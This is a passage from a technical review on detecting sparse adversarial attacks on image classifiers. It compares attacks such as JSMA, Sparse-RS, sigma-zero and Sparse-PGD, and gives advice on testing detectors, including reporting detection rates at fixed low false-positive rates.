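which equals k when k values change by the same amount.

An attack may not use its whole budget, so Shirian and colleagues also matched perturbations image by image. For each successful capped perturbation, they recorded the L1 norm and ran the uncapped attack on the same image with that norm as its budget. The two perturbations in each pair have about the same L1 norm but differ in concentration.

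However, the two versions of a perturbation can't match on every measure of size at once. Rearranging the formula gives ‖δ‖₂ = ‖δ‖₁/√S, so at the same L1 norm, a perturbation with four times the effective number of values has half the L2 norm. An experimenter should therefore run the test twice, once with L1 norms matched and once with L2 norms matched. If the detector does worse on the concentrated version by about the same amount both times, size is unlikely to be the reason.

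To match confidence and success as well, both versions should run until the wrong class leads by the same margin, with the same target class if there is one, and the test should keep only images on which both succeed. The cap should be applied during the search, not by clipping the finished sparse perturbation. Shirian and colleagues found that clipping afterwards lowered the success rate by up to 88 points compared with capping during the search, so many of the clipped images would be failed attacks.

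The experimenter can then train a detector on the most spread-out version and test it on each of the others. The transfer loss is how much worse it does on each version than a detector trained on that version. Because the versions share the same original images, McNemar's test can compare them using only the images on which the results differ. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) uses this test for network intrusion detectors.

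The test should cover several pixel budgets to show whether the loss in detection performance grows steadily as the attack becomes sparser. In the statistical model, the overlap between a flat template and a change to k of n input values is at most √(k/n). For a CIFAR-10 image, if all three colour values change in each altered pixel, this limit falls from 0.31 with 100 altered pixels to 0.07 with five. A detector that behaves like the template should therefore lose more performance at smaller budgets, provided the perturbations have the same L2 norm.

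### Why JSMA no longer represents sparse attacks

JSMA is a weak attack when the number of pixels it can change is strictly limited. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) allowed several attacks to change 50 of the 50,176 pixels in each ImageNet photograph. *SparseFool* (2018) had left JSMA out of its ImageNet tests because it needed too much computation, and Croce and colleagues used a faster variant that computes one gradient instead of one for each class. Two classifiers mislabelled 43% and 40% of the images after this variant, and 98% and 96% after the Sparse-RS attack. These figures include images that the classifiers mislabelled before any attack.

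Newer attacks can also succeed with far fewer changes. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 11 changed colour values on a CIFAR-10 classifier that is robust to L-infinity attacks, and five on an ordinary ImageNet classifier. JSMA's average of 58 on CIFAR-10 is not directly comparable because JSMA had to make the classifier output a chosen class. Still, 58 is at the border of the dense regime in the statistical theory, while 11 is in the middle regime. Five changes among the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input are in the sparsest regime, where different tests work best. A detector that catches JSMA might therefore miss these attacks, or catch them more easily.

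Sparse attacks may also differ in how they arrange their changes. JSMA treats every colour value separately, but *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that change whole pixels or groups of neighbouring pixels. A detector's good results on scattered pixels may not carry over to groups.

### Sparse-RS, sigma-zero and Sparse-PGD

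Sparse-RS is a random search that needs only the classifier's scores. It starts by setting every colour value in k random pixels to 0 or 1. At each step it swaps some of these pixels for others and keeps the swap only if it brings the classifier closer to a mistake. Because it always uses its full budget of k pixels and gives them extreme colours, detectors that look for isolated extreme values might do well against it.

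Sigma-zero looks for the smallest number of changes that fools the classifier. Counting changes gives no useful gradient, so it replaces the count with a smooth approximation,

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, and a change of 0.01 counts as only 0.09. At each step, the attack also removes changes smaller than a threshold, which rises while the classifier is wrong and falls while it is right. Without this removal step, the attack would change every value slightly.

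*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) presents an attack of the same name that limits how many pixels it can change. The attack treats a perturbation as the product of a mask that selects the pixels and a set of values for the changes, and it uses gradients to improve both. If the attack keeps failing and the mask stops changing, it restarts the mask at random. Zhong and Liu also combine Sparse-PGD with a black-box sparse attack in a test called Sparse-AutoAttack.

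*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) compares all three under fixed pixel budgets and introduces a fourth attack, GRS. GRS uses gradients to propose pixel swaps but, like Sparse-RS, keeps only those that help. The table gives the percentage of images that the classifier still labelled correctly, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. Sparse-PGD has two versions, and the table shows the stronger one for each classifier.

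| Classifier and budget | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sigma-zero | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, 5 pixels | 8.7 | 6.8 | 26.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L-infinity attacks (Gowal), 20 pixels | 9.4 | 7.2 | 23.3 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on Sparse-PGD (sTRADES), 20 pixels | 80.5 | 61.4 | 85.8 | 58.0 |
| ImageNet, ordinary, 50 pixels | 3.7 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet, robust transformer, 50 pixels | 30.5 | 40.3 | 37.2 | 26.4 |

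No older attack is always the strongest. The classifier trained on Sparse-PGD looks much more robust against that attack than against Sparse-RS, and a detector trained and tested on one sparse attack could likewise look better than it is.

Cinà and colleagues had ranked the attacks differently. In their fixed-budget tests, which included Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS, Sigma-zero did best in 17 of 18 configurations. But they counted colour values instead of pixels and gave most attacks 1,000 steps instead of 10,000. Croce and colleagues warn that budgets in pixels and in colour values are not directly comparable.

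The November comparison did not include JSMA, but its results suggest why JSMA needs so many changes. JSMA uses gradients to choose which values to change, and it never reverses a choice. A gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change, whereas a sparse attack may move a pixel across its whole range. On nine robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, the correlation between the predicted and true effects of changing another pixel was 0.10 to 0.28. On ImageNet it ranged from −0.21 to 0.04.

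### An uneven loss surface

Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, found a related problem when they trained classifiers to resist sparse attacks. To save time, they trained on a one-step version of Sparse-PGD. The resulting classifier labelled 90% of images correctly under that one-step attack but none under Sparse-AutoAttack, though both attacks could change at most 20 pixels. Training on the 20-step version of Sparse-PGD raised accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack to 36.2%.

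The researchers conclude that the one-step attack had picked poor pixels. Scaling down its changes never brought accuracy below 69%. They describe the loss surface for L0 attacks as more "craggy" than for other norms. As the classifier's weights change slightly during training, the worst sparse perturbation can move to entirely different pixels, which can make the gradient jump. The jump can be larger when the old and new perturbations are farther apart. Two perturbations with an L2 limit of 0.5 are at most 1 apart, but two that each fully change a different set of 20 colour pixels can be √120, or about 11, apart.

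This result concerns classifiers, but it suggests a risk for detectors too. If small differences in the classifier or the starting point make a sparse attack change different pixels, examples from one weak attack may cover only a small share of the sparse perturbations that work. A developer who adds sparse attacks to a detector's training set should probably use several strong ones.

Researchers have tested few detectors against the newer sparse attacks. The six cross-attack studies predate sigma-zero and Sparse-PGD, and none of them used Sparse-RS. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) includes sigma-zero in its tests of malware classifiers, some of which have a detector that sets suspicious inputs aside. Most of the evidence on detecting sparse attacks in single images still comes from JSMA.

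### AUC and false alarms

Even in a well-designed test, AUC alone can hide how many attacks a detector catches at a low false positive rate. Hypothetical detector A gives 90% of attacked images higher scores than any clean image and scores the other 10% as if they were clean. Its AUC is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95, and it catches 90% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Hypothetical detector B's scores for clean and attacked images follow normal distributions of equal width whose means are 2.33 standard deviations apart. Its AUC is also 0.95, but it catches only 50% of attacks at the same false positive rate.

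*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* points out that AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones no operator would use. In the LID results above, for example, an AUC of 83% came with a detection rate of only about 40%.

False alarms matter most when attacks are rare. Feature squeezing caught 84% of one set of JSMA examples on CIFAR-10 with a false positive rate of about 5%. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, a million inputs contain 1,000 attacks and 999,000 clean images. The detector would raise 840 real alarms and 49,950 false ones, so only 1.7% of its alarms would be real. With the same detection rate, 7.8% would be real at a false positive rate of 1%, and 46% at 0.1%. Two detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested on CIFAR-10 needed a false positive rate of 40% to catch 70% of attacks. At the same attack frequency, fewer than one in 500 of their alarms would be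 real.

Studies should therefore report the detection rate at a fixed low false positive rate, such as 1%, and set the threshold using only clean images. The intrusion study does this at 1%, and *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) does it at 2% for a detector of attacked images. Setting the threshold this way also avoids the failure described earlier, in which JSMA images score above every clean image but below a threshold chosen for dense attacks.

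Measuring a low false positive rate requires many clean images. A detector with a 1% rate raises about ten false alarms on 1,000 clean images, and chance typically shifts that count by three. On 10,000 images, it raises about 100, give or take ten. Adding clean images is easy because it doesn't require running an attack.

The intrusion study also trains its detectors with one whole family of attacks left out at a time. The same test on images would exclude every sparse attack from training, not just JSMA, because AEPecker transferred well from one sparse attack to another.

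A detector that passes all these tests may still be insecure. The tests use fixed attacks, so they measure how well the detector generalises, but adaptive attackers have defeated many published detectors, including all ten that Carlini and Wagner examined.
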